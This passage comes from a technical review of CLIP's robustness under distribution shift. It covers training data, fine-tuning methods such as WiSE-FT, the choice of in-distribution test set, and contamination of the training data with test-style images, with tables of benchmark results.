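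Most of that lead comes from ImageNet-O, where the Mamba model scored 48.1% and the transformer 40.1%. ImageNet-O tests confidence on unknown classes, so it does not measure accuracy under the usual kind of shift. On the other four sets, the Mamba model averaged about 32.0% and the transformer about 31.5%. A version of the Mamba model with a different text network beat the same transformer by 2.8 points on ImageNet. A half-point lead on shifted images is no more than one would expect from a more accurate model, so the study gives little evidence that the architecture improves effective robustness.

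Data selection has better support. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al.) tests 36 models on colour changes, two families of geometric masks, swapped backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. It measures each model's failure rate, which is the share of its originally correct classifications that become wrong after the change.

A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. But large models tend to be trained on large datasets. In a fit that included both factors, the reduction per tenfold increase was only 0.46 points for data and 12.53 points for model size. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned without captions from 142 million curated images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. Two of Google's SigLIP models nearly matched it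 after training on about 155 times as many images.

The table shows failure rates, in percent, for four CLIP models of the same nominal size, ViT-L/14, trained on different data.

| Training data | Images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, strongest level | Heaviest circle mask | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 9.5 | 51.6 | 83.0 | 27.1 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 8.3 | 45.5 | 77.3 | 24.3 |
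| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 9.0 | 41.6 | 87.7 | 24.0 |
| LAION and COYO (EVA02) | 2 billion | 6.3 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 18.5 |

Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the EVA02 model's lead to its combination of data sources, but EVA models also learn by filling in hidden parts of images, so the lead is hard to attribute to data alone. The first three rows make a cleaner comparison. DFN-2B, which was selected with a quality filter, handles corruptions better than either MetaCLIP model but heavy masks worse than both. The team suspects that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects. As with Nguyen's six sources, a choice of data that helps with one kind of change can hurt with another.

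These failure rates do not measure effective robustness, because they are not compared with the accuracy a linear fit would predict, and because five of the six categories use altered images.

### What "the data causes it" leaves open

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the *diversity* of its training images, but their experiments compare whole datasets. YFCC differs from ImageNet in subject matter, the share of cluttered scenes, how photographers chose their pictures, and much else. The experiments show that some of these differences matter, but not which ones. If diversity were a single measurable property, one would expect Nguyen's six sources to rank in the same order on every shifted test set, but the order changes.

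Drawings and paintings on the web plausibly explain the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they can hardly explain the gain on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs. On ImageNetV2, models trained on each of Nguyen's six sources fall on the same line. Either the sources share some property that ImageNet lacks, or part of the gain depends on treating ImageNet as the in-distribution test for models that never trained on it.

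OpenAI has not released the 400 million image–text pairs it used to train CLIP, so outside researchers cannot examine the images that supposedly explain the model's scores. They have to use public substitutes and, in most of the controlled experiments, far weaker models.

When Radford and his co-authors trained an ImageNet classifier on CLIP's frozen features, accuracy on sketches and renditions fell. CLIP's robustness therefore depends both on the web images it was trained on and on how the final layer learned to use its features.

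## What fine-tuning does to the gain

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on labelled examples of a particular task. Developers usually let it change every weight, but some train only the last layer, as OpenAI did when it fitted a classifier to CLIP's features. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by nine percentage points but lowered its accuracy on sketches and renditions. The drop is puzzling because the network started with what CLIP had learned from the web, and fine-tuning only showed it more photographs.

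### A gain that peaks and then disappears

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and calculated effective robustness after every pass through the training data to track its loss during fine-tuning. Most of the networks were BiT models, a family of ResNets that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21K, or on JFT, its internal set of 300 million labelled images.

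Networks that started from random weights stayed close to the line throughout. Pretrained networks rose above it, were furthest above it partway through fine-tuning, and then moved back toward it. During that decline, their accuracy on the shifted images kept rising, but by less than the line predicts from their growing ordinary accuracy, so a fall in effective robustness doesn't always mean a worse model. By the end of fine-tuning, the gain on ImageNetV2 was gone. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer, did not alter the pattern.

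The peak was higher with larger and more varied pretraining sets and with larger networks. An extra round of training on ImageNet before the final fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about one point. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy.

None of this stopped the later decline, and neither did the team's remedies. The most obvious remedy was to keep the network from forgetting its earlier training. When the team fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

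At their peak, the pretrained networks also made unusual predictions. Every ordinary model in the comparison group misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT network got 237 of these right, about a tenth, and the researchers found no pattern when they looked through them. By the end of fine-tuning, that network's mistakes overlapped with those of ordinary models about as much as ordinary models' mistakes overlap with each other. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the line, which depends on models making similar mistakes.

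### How training can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, attribute the weaker out-of-distribution performance to the order in which a network learns. The last layer usually starts from random weights or zeros. While it is still wrong, training also changes the layers below it to suit only the training images.

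Their argument uses a network with two linear layers, and a tiny version with invented numbers shows how it works. An input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. The network computes

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained feature and $v$ is the last layer. Pretraining has found a perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and $v$ starts at 0. In every training example $x_2$ is 0.

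Training only the last layer raises $v$ to 1 and makes the network correct on all inputs. Under full fine-tuning, $b_1$ and $v$ both grow until $v b_1 = 1$, while $b_2$ does not change because the training data contain no information about it. With very small training steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $b_1 = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. The network is then correct on the training examples, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Stopping early does not help, because $v$ rises from 0 and never exceeds 0.79.

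The remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error remains to distort the feature. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The zero-shot row comes from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), and the other rows come from Kumar and colleagues.

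| Training on ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| Whole network | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| Last layer only | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Last layer, then whole network | 81.7 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model recovers about 20 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. The model is still almost five points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R. Over ten shifts, including satellite images and CIFAR-10 variants, average out-of-distribution accuracy was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for training the last layer alone and 68.9% for the two steps in sequence.

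The theory also predicts when full fine-tuning should beat last-layer training, and two tests matched its predictions. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning was more accurate on shifted animal photographs (71% vs. 66%). It was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set (92.3% vs. 82.7%).

The direct evidence of distortion is less convincing. In the linear theory, features change only in directions that the training data cover, but fine-tuning a ResNet-50 moved the features of OOD images nearly as much as those of ID images (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average). Training the last layer first cut both changes by a factor of almost 20, so this remedy does protect the features, even if the mechanism in deep networks is less clear-cut than in the linear theory.

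### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, start from zero-shot CLIP, whose last layer already works because it comes from the class names. They fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then average it with the original, weight by weight. The method is called WiSE-FT. With $\theta_0$ for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

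$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a weight is 0.20 in the original and 0.30 after fine-tuning, it becomes 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. Trying other values of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

Averaging the two networks' weights works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the path between them. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces one that does no better than guessing. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest CLIP model. "Average shift" is the mean over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

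| Model | ImageNet | Average shift | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ($\alpha = 0$) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned ($\alpha = 1$) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Averaged ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

On a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the models form a curve as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The curve climbs to the right from the zero-shot model, bends, and drops to the fine-tuned one. Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, halfway between the endpoints. The averaged network beats both figures by more than five points.

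Part of the explanation is that each model tends to be more confident on the kinds of images it classifies well. Wortsman and colleagues showed this for models with a fine-tuned last layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a lemon 4 for "lemon" and 1 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 2 and 2.5. The averages are 3 and 1.75, so the averaged model correctly answers "lemon", as the more confident zero-shot model did. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the fine-tuned model is more often the confident one.

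Averaging also protects developers from poor robustness that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal. Ten passes of fine-tuning at two different learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted test sets differed by up to 8 points. Beyond ImageNet, WiSE-FT added 3.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images from new regions and 6.2 on wildlife camera images, and lost at most 0.3 points on the ordinary test sets.

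### How much effective robustness survives

The averaged model is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on all five shifted sets, but it is also ten points more accurate on ImageNet, so the line predicts more from it. Andreassen and colleagues publish their fitted line for ImageNetV2:

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{V2}}) = 0.9225 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 0.4896$$

Applying it to the accuracies from Wortsman's team gives the effective robustness in the last column.

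| Model | ImageNet (%) | Predicted on ImageNetV2 (%) | Measured (%) | $\rho$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | −0.1 |
| Last layer fine-tuned, averaged | 83.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | +2.8 |
| Whole network fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8 | 77.7 | 79.5 | +1.8 |

WiSE-FT on the whole network keeps less than a third of the original gain in percentage points, or about 40% of the distance above the line on logit axes. Predictions for models above about 83% on ImageNet are extrapolations, but a small error in the slope would not close a four-point gap. The averaged model is only 0.4 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R but ten points more accurate on ImageNet, so its effective robustness on ImageNet-R has almost certainly fallen too.

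Feature distortion cannot explain all the losses in the table, because fitting only the last layer leaves CLIP's features untouched yet removes nearly the whole gain on ImageNetV2. Distortion better explains the large losses on renditions and ImageNet-A, which occur mainly when the whole network is fine-tuned.

None of the fine-tuning methods described here substantially raises ImageNet accuracy while keeping all of CLIP's effective robustness. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 in WiSE-FT would keep all of it, but that is the same as not fine-tuning. WiSE-FT does have positive relative robustness against the zero-shot model.

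### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods change the fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise networks whose outputs fluctuate sharply as one image is blended into another. They fit a polynomial to the outputs across the blends and penalise its higher-degree terms.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 53.7% to 55.3%. Accuracy rose on every set, with the largest gain on ImageNet-A, from 36.6% to 39.8%. Zero-shot CLIP of the same size averages 58.4% on the five sets, so the penalty recovers about a third of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning loses. Combining the penalty with weight averaging beat weight averaging alone at every value of $\alpha$.

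In that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning left the same CLIP model with 65.3% accuracy on renditions, compared with 52.4% in Kumar's experiment, although ImageNet accuracy was nearly identical. A published gain over "standard fine-tuning" can therefore depend heavily on how carefully the researchers ran the standard version.

Another approach leaves the pretrained network unchanged. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) trains several small add-on networks on 2 to 16 labelled images per class and averages their outputs. The average was more accurate and more robust than any single add-on. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT's weight averaging to language models that solve mathematics problems.

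### ImageNet-RIB: when more pretraining data backfires

Most of the experiments on CLIP so far fine-tuned it on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Many users have far fewer. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB for this case. It uses eight shifted sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet photographs. The team fine-tuned a model on one set, tested it on the other seven and repeated this until each set had served for training. With $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ for accuracy on set $j$ beforehand and $A_i^{(j)}$ for accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the score for set $i$ is the average relative robustness:

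$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

The table applies the team's average changes to the models' average starting accuracies on the eight sets. The models are all ViT-B/16s that had already been through a round of training on ImageNet. Figures are percentages.

| Pretraining data | Before | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer only | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
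| ImageNet | 41.8 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 56.6 | 51.1 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | 58.6 | 42.5 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs | 60.4 | 22.3 | 58.4 | 38.8 |

The two models with web-scale pretraining started highest and ended lowest after ordinary fine-tuning. Even with WiSE-FT, they ended about 18 and 22 points below where they began. The sharp drop also occurred after pretraining on 400 million LAION pairs, but not after pretraining on 100 million. Training only the last layer lowered the CLIP models' results by just two points, leaving them level with the best ImageNet-21K result.

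A drop from 60% to 22% looks more like general damage to the network than a loss of robustness. ImageNet-RIB's main experiments used one learning rate for every model, and a rate that suits an ImageNet network may be too high for CLIP. Wortsman's results show that CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift is sensitive to the learning rate. ImageNet-RIB is therefore stronger evidence against fine-tuning CLIP with default settings on a small dataset than against large pretraining sets themselves. With a few thousand labelled images, training only the last layer is safer.

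## Which test set should count as in-distribution

Researchers usually calculate CLIP's effective robustness with ImageNet as the in-distribution (ID) test set, although CLIP was trained on captioned web images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that this choice accounts for CLIP's apparent gain in effective robustness.

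### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with what ordinary models of the same ID accuracy achieve.
2. ID accuracy is meant to be accuracy on images like the training images. ImageNet meets that condition for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for a CLIP model trained on web data such as YFCC or LAION.
3. Models tend to do worse on a test set that does not match their training data. CLIP's ImageNet score is therefore low for a model of its general ability, the line predicts too little, and the shortfall looks like robustness.
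4. Nothing in the definition favours ImageNet over a test set made from YFCC, and switching between them can reverse the result.

The first two steps follow from the definitions. The other two are claims about how models behave, so the team had to test them.

### The reversal

Shi and colleagues made a labelled test set from YFCC using much the same automatic search for class names as Fang and colleagues, but they searched the pictures' tags. For every class with at least 100 matching pictures, they held out 50 from training, which gave 22,550 pictures in 451 classes. LAION has no tags, so they searched the whole caption, which gave 20,400 pictures in 408 classes.

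The team then compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the line for the YFCC models is higher except at very low accuracies. When YFCC is the ID test set instead, the line for the ImageNet models is mostly higher. On ImageNet-R, switching the ID test set to YFCC removes the YFCC models' lead, but the ImageNet models do not overtake them.

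This effect also appears in models trained without captions. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do better on CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, than models trained on CIFAR-10 with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but worse than those with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Two invented models show how this can happen.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | YFCC accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
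| ImageNet | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| YFCC | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The YFCC model and the ImageNet model are equally accurate on ImageNetV2, so the one with lower in-distribution accuracy counts as more robust. That is the YFCC model if ImageNet is the in-distribution test set, and the ImageNet model if YFCC is.

### A plane instead of a line

The team's remedy is to use both ID accuracies. With $x$ for accuracy on one ID test set and $y$ for accuracy on the other, the expected accuracy on the shifted set is

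$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is still the measured accuracy minus the expected one.

On logit axes, the expected accuracies form a plane. With $w_x = 0.7$, $w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.14$, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 50% for both hypothetical models, so neither has effective robustness.

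The team fitted a plane for ImageNet and LAION to 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 on mixtures of the two. Training on subsets of the data gave the models a wide range of accuracies. The table compares the plane with a line fitted to the same models using ImageNet accuracy alone. Its last two columns give the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models in percentage points.

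| Shifted set | $R^2$, line | $R^2$, plane | LAION models, line | LAION models, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The original difference between the two groups is larger than 5.96 points. The line is fitted to all the models, so the ImageNet models are on average 5.05 points below it and the groups are 11 points apart. With the plane, the groups are level. In the same kind of comparison, the average gain of the YFCC models falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

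Adding a second predictor can never lower $R^2$ on the models used for the fit, so small increases such as ObjectNet's mean little. The increase on ImageNet-R is far too large to dismiss this way. The team also fitted the plane without the mixed models and used it to predict those models' accuracy. The average error was 1.56 points on ImageNet-R and 2.62 on ImageNet-Sketch, only slightly higher than when the fit included them.

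### Models outside the fit

Predicting the accuracy of other kinds of models is a harder test of the plane. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and models trained with SLIP. SLIP adds SimCLR's comparison of altered copies of an image to CLIP's training. They also fine-tuned their own CLIP models on ImageNet, with and without WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, and "average" is the mean over the four shifted test sets.

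| Model | Pretraining data | Average, line | Average, plane | ImageNet-R, line | ImageNet-R, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | LAION-400M | +22.6 | +1.3 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | LAION | −1.3 | +2.0 | −4.5 | +2.3 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.3 | +4.7 | +13.1 | +7.4 |
| SLIP, zero-shot | YFCC | +10.6 | +3.2 | +14.5 | +5.8 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.3 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +1.8 |

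OpenCLIP's gain on ImageNet-R shrinks by four fifths, but the remaining 7.5 points are more than most interventions achieve on any natural shift. Its average gain is only 1.3 points, partly because it falls 1.3 points below the plane on both ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The OpenCLIP models are also close to a single observation, since they are all ViT-B/32 networks trained on LAION-400M and their results differ by less than a quarter of a point. The plane was fit mostly to ResNets trained on at most 15 million images, so the 7.5 points may be real robustness or an extrapolation error.

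The team draws no firm conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT. SLIP trains on altered images and WiSE-FT edits the weights directly, so each model's training distribution is unclear. The largest remaining gain is 10.2 points, for WiSE-FT models on ImageNet-Sketch.

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet removes CLIP's effective robustness by the usual measure. Oddly, by the new measure it raises the LAION models' effective robustness from none to an average of 2.0 points, including 7.5 on sketches. A likely reason is that fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the LAION test set, so the plane predicts lower out-of-distribution accuracy. If so, a model can gain effective robustness by getting worse at one of the ID tests, as it can under the usual measure.

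### Does the second test set remove real robustness?

With the plane, part of CLIP's skill with drawings may count as ID accuracy. By one estimate, renditions make up about 14% of LAION. If the LAION test set has the same share, a model that is 40 points more accurate on renditions scores 5.6 points higher on that test set for that reason alone. The plane then predicts higher accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, so that part of the model's advantage with sketches no longer counts as robustness.

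The fitting procedure makes this more serious. Taori and colleagues fit their line only to standard models, so that a new kind of model can stand out from it, but the plane is fitted to the LAION models as well. A model that does unusually well on LAION for its ImageNet accuracy almost certainly learned from LAION, so the pair of scores identifies its training data. If web training made every LAION model better at recognising drawings, the regression would attribute that benefit to the higher LAION scores, and the models' effective robustness would be near zero. A value near zero therefore shows that two ID scores are enough to predict a LAION model's accuracy on renditions, but LAION models could still have an advantage there.

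Defenders of the plane can reply that drawings are not out-of-distribution for a model that trained on them, so their effect should be removed. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) supports this argument for renditions. It compares ResNets trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on only the natural photographs in LAION. On renditions, these CLIP models had much less effective robustness than CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION images.

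On shifted photographs, however, removing the drawings did not change effective robustness, so something else must explain CLIP's gain there. The choice of ID test may well explain the gain on ImageNetV2, where using the plane reduces OpenCLIP's gain from 4.7 points to 0.4. OpenAI's CLIP has a similar gain on that set, but the same calculation can't be done without its training data.

### Why many researchers still use ImageNet

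*Interpreting CLIP* accepts that no model is significantly more robust than the others when YFCC is the source distribution, but keeps ImageNet as the reference because CLIP's advantage is clear there. That describes the choice more than it justifies it. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) give a better reason in *LCA-on-the-Line*. They call ID and OOD "relative concepts" and treat ImageNet as a fixed anchor for comparing models, regardless of their training data. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still calls ImageNet the "in-distribution" test.

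For some purposes, ImageNet only needs to serve as a common reference point. OpenAI's CLIP matches a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and is far better on the renditions in ImageNet-R. That result holds whichever test set counts as in-distribution, and it is all that someone sorting drawings into ImageNet classes needs to know. The objection to treating ImageNet as in-distribution applies when researchers use the same figures to claim that CLIP has learned to generalise beyond its training data.

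The choice of shifted set can favour one group of models too. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set built around the mistakes of a CLIP model. The researchers collected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept animals for which the model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The set covers 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on easier backgrounds and 5,926 on harder ones. The model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

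The team concludes that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. The table pairs models from the team's results that have nearly the same accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 |
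| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 |

The CLIP models score between zero and about four points below their ImageNet counterparts. Using a CLIP model's failures to choose the photographs lowers the scores of similar models, just as ImageNet-A lowers ResNet-50's, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that ImageNet training is better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that the models' reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the drops on CounterAnimal.

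### When the training data are secret

The plane works only if researchers know what each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data. Shi and colleagues also note that the two ID test sets must resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, which is doubtful for LAION and ImageNet-Sketch because LAION contains sketches. They tested only two training sources at a time, since each additional source requires many more trained models. The plane does not replace the line for models trained on the same data. Among the LAION models, the two methods tend to give opposite rankings on ImageNetV2 (rank correlation −0.49).

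One way around secret data is to look at the kinds of mistakes a model makes on ImageNet. *LCA-on-the-Line* uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. If $y$ is the correct class and $y'$ the model's wrong answer, the distance between them is

$$D(y', y) = f(y) - f\big(N(y, y')\big)$$

Here $N$ is the most specific category that contains both classes, and $f$ measures how specific a category is. Calling an ostrich a crane gives a smaller distance than calling it a lion, because ostriches and cranes are both birds. The score is the average distance over the images the model gets wrong.

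The team compared 36 ImageNet-trained models with 39 models trained with language. The table gives the $R^2$ for predicting accuracy on each shifted set from one ImageNet measurement.

| Shifted set | From ImageNet accuracy | From severity of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

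For example, CLIP's ResNet-50 is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet (57.9% against 73.3%), but its mistakes are milder and it does better on ObjectNet (39.8% against 31.6%). The method needs no information about training data and works fairly well with hierarchies generated automatically from a trained model's features. It fails on ImageNetV2, where the choice of ID test most clearly matters. It also doesn't show whether milder mistakes explain CLIP's robustness or are another result of the same training.

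*Interpreting CLIP* proposes outlier features as a sign of robustness for the same situation. It averages a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version in different proportions and finds that kurtosis, a measure of outlier features, closely follows effective robustness. But it calculates effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference, so this evidence depends on the disputed choice.

Recovering secret training data from the model itself is unreliable. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that nearly all test sets for these methods are flawed, because a program that never queries the model can often do better than chance on them.

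Researchers can substitute public data for private training data if they assume the two are similar. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, uses open models' training data as part of its argument that certain images are also unfamiliar to closed models. For CLIP, researchers could likewise fit the plane with LAION in place of OpenAI's 400 million pairs. LAION might contain a different share of drawings, which matters most for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Repeating the calculation with several public datasets would show how much the answer depends on the assumption.

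## Whether CLIP had already seen the test styles

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are out-of-distribution tests for a model trained on ImageNet, whose annotators were told to leave out drawings and paintings. LAION's web crawl had no such rule, so a CLIP model trained on LAION may do well on drawings partly because its training data included them. Blurry and noisy web pictures may similarly help it on ImageNet-C. The training data could contain copies of the test images, or it could contain other pictures in the same style, which is called domain contamination. Copies explain little of CLIP's advantage, but pictures in the same style explain much of it on renditions.

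### Near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for near-copies of images in six test sets. They converted every image into a CLIP feature vector and counted a training image as a near-copy if its vector was within 0.05 of a test image's vector. The last column gives the share of test images whose closest match is in LAION-400M rather than in ImageNet's training set.

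| Test set | Images | Near-copies in ImageNet training set | Near-copies in LAION-400M | Closer to LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 97.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 87.9 |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 47.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 39.0 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 16.8 |

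About 3.1% of the sketches have a near-copy in LAION-400M. Even if CLIP got all of these right only because of the copies, they would add only three points to its score. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M beats an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on sketches by 22 points (49.4% against 27.6%). ImageNet models also benefit from copies, since 2.7% of the validation images have a near-copy in the ImageNet training set.

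The results in the last column are a bigger problem for CLIP. Almost every sketch has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet, and CLIP is more accurate on sketches with close matches. It classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest LAION picture was quite different, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. Having seen similar pictures may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy, because a conventional drawing of a common object is both easy to recognise and likely to have lookalikes online.

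### Retraining without the lookalikes

To test how much the lookalikes matter, the team removed them and retrained CLIP. They started from LAION-200M, the half of LAION-400M that remains after deleting pictures that nearly repeat each other, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet training image $z$. They then deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar to $t$ than that:

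$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two pictures' CLIP vectors. Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a panda has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Pruning removes a LAION drawing of a panda with a similarity of 0.8 but keeps a LAION photograph of a panda with a similarity of 0.5, so no picture left in the training data is closer to the sketch than that ImageNet photograph. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained ViT-B/32 models in percent.

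| Removed from the training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Lookalikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
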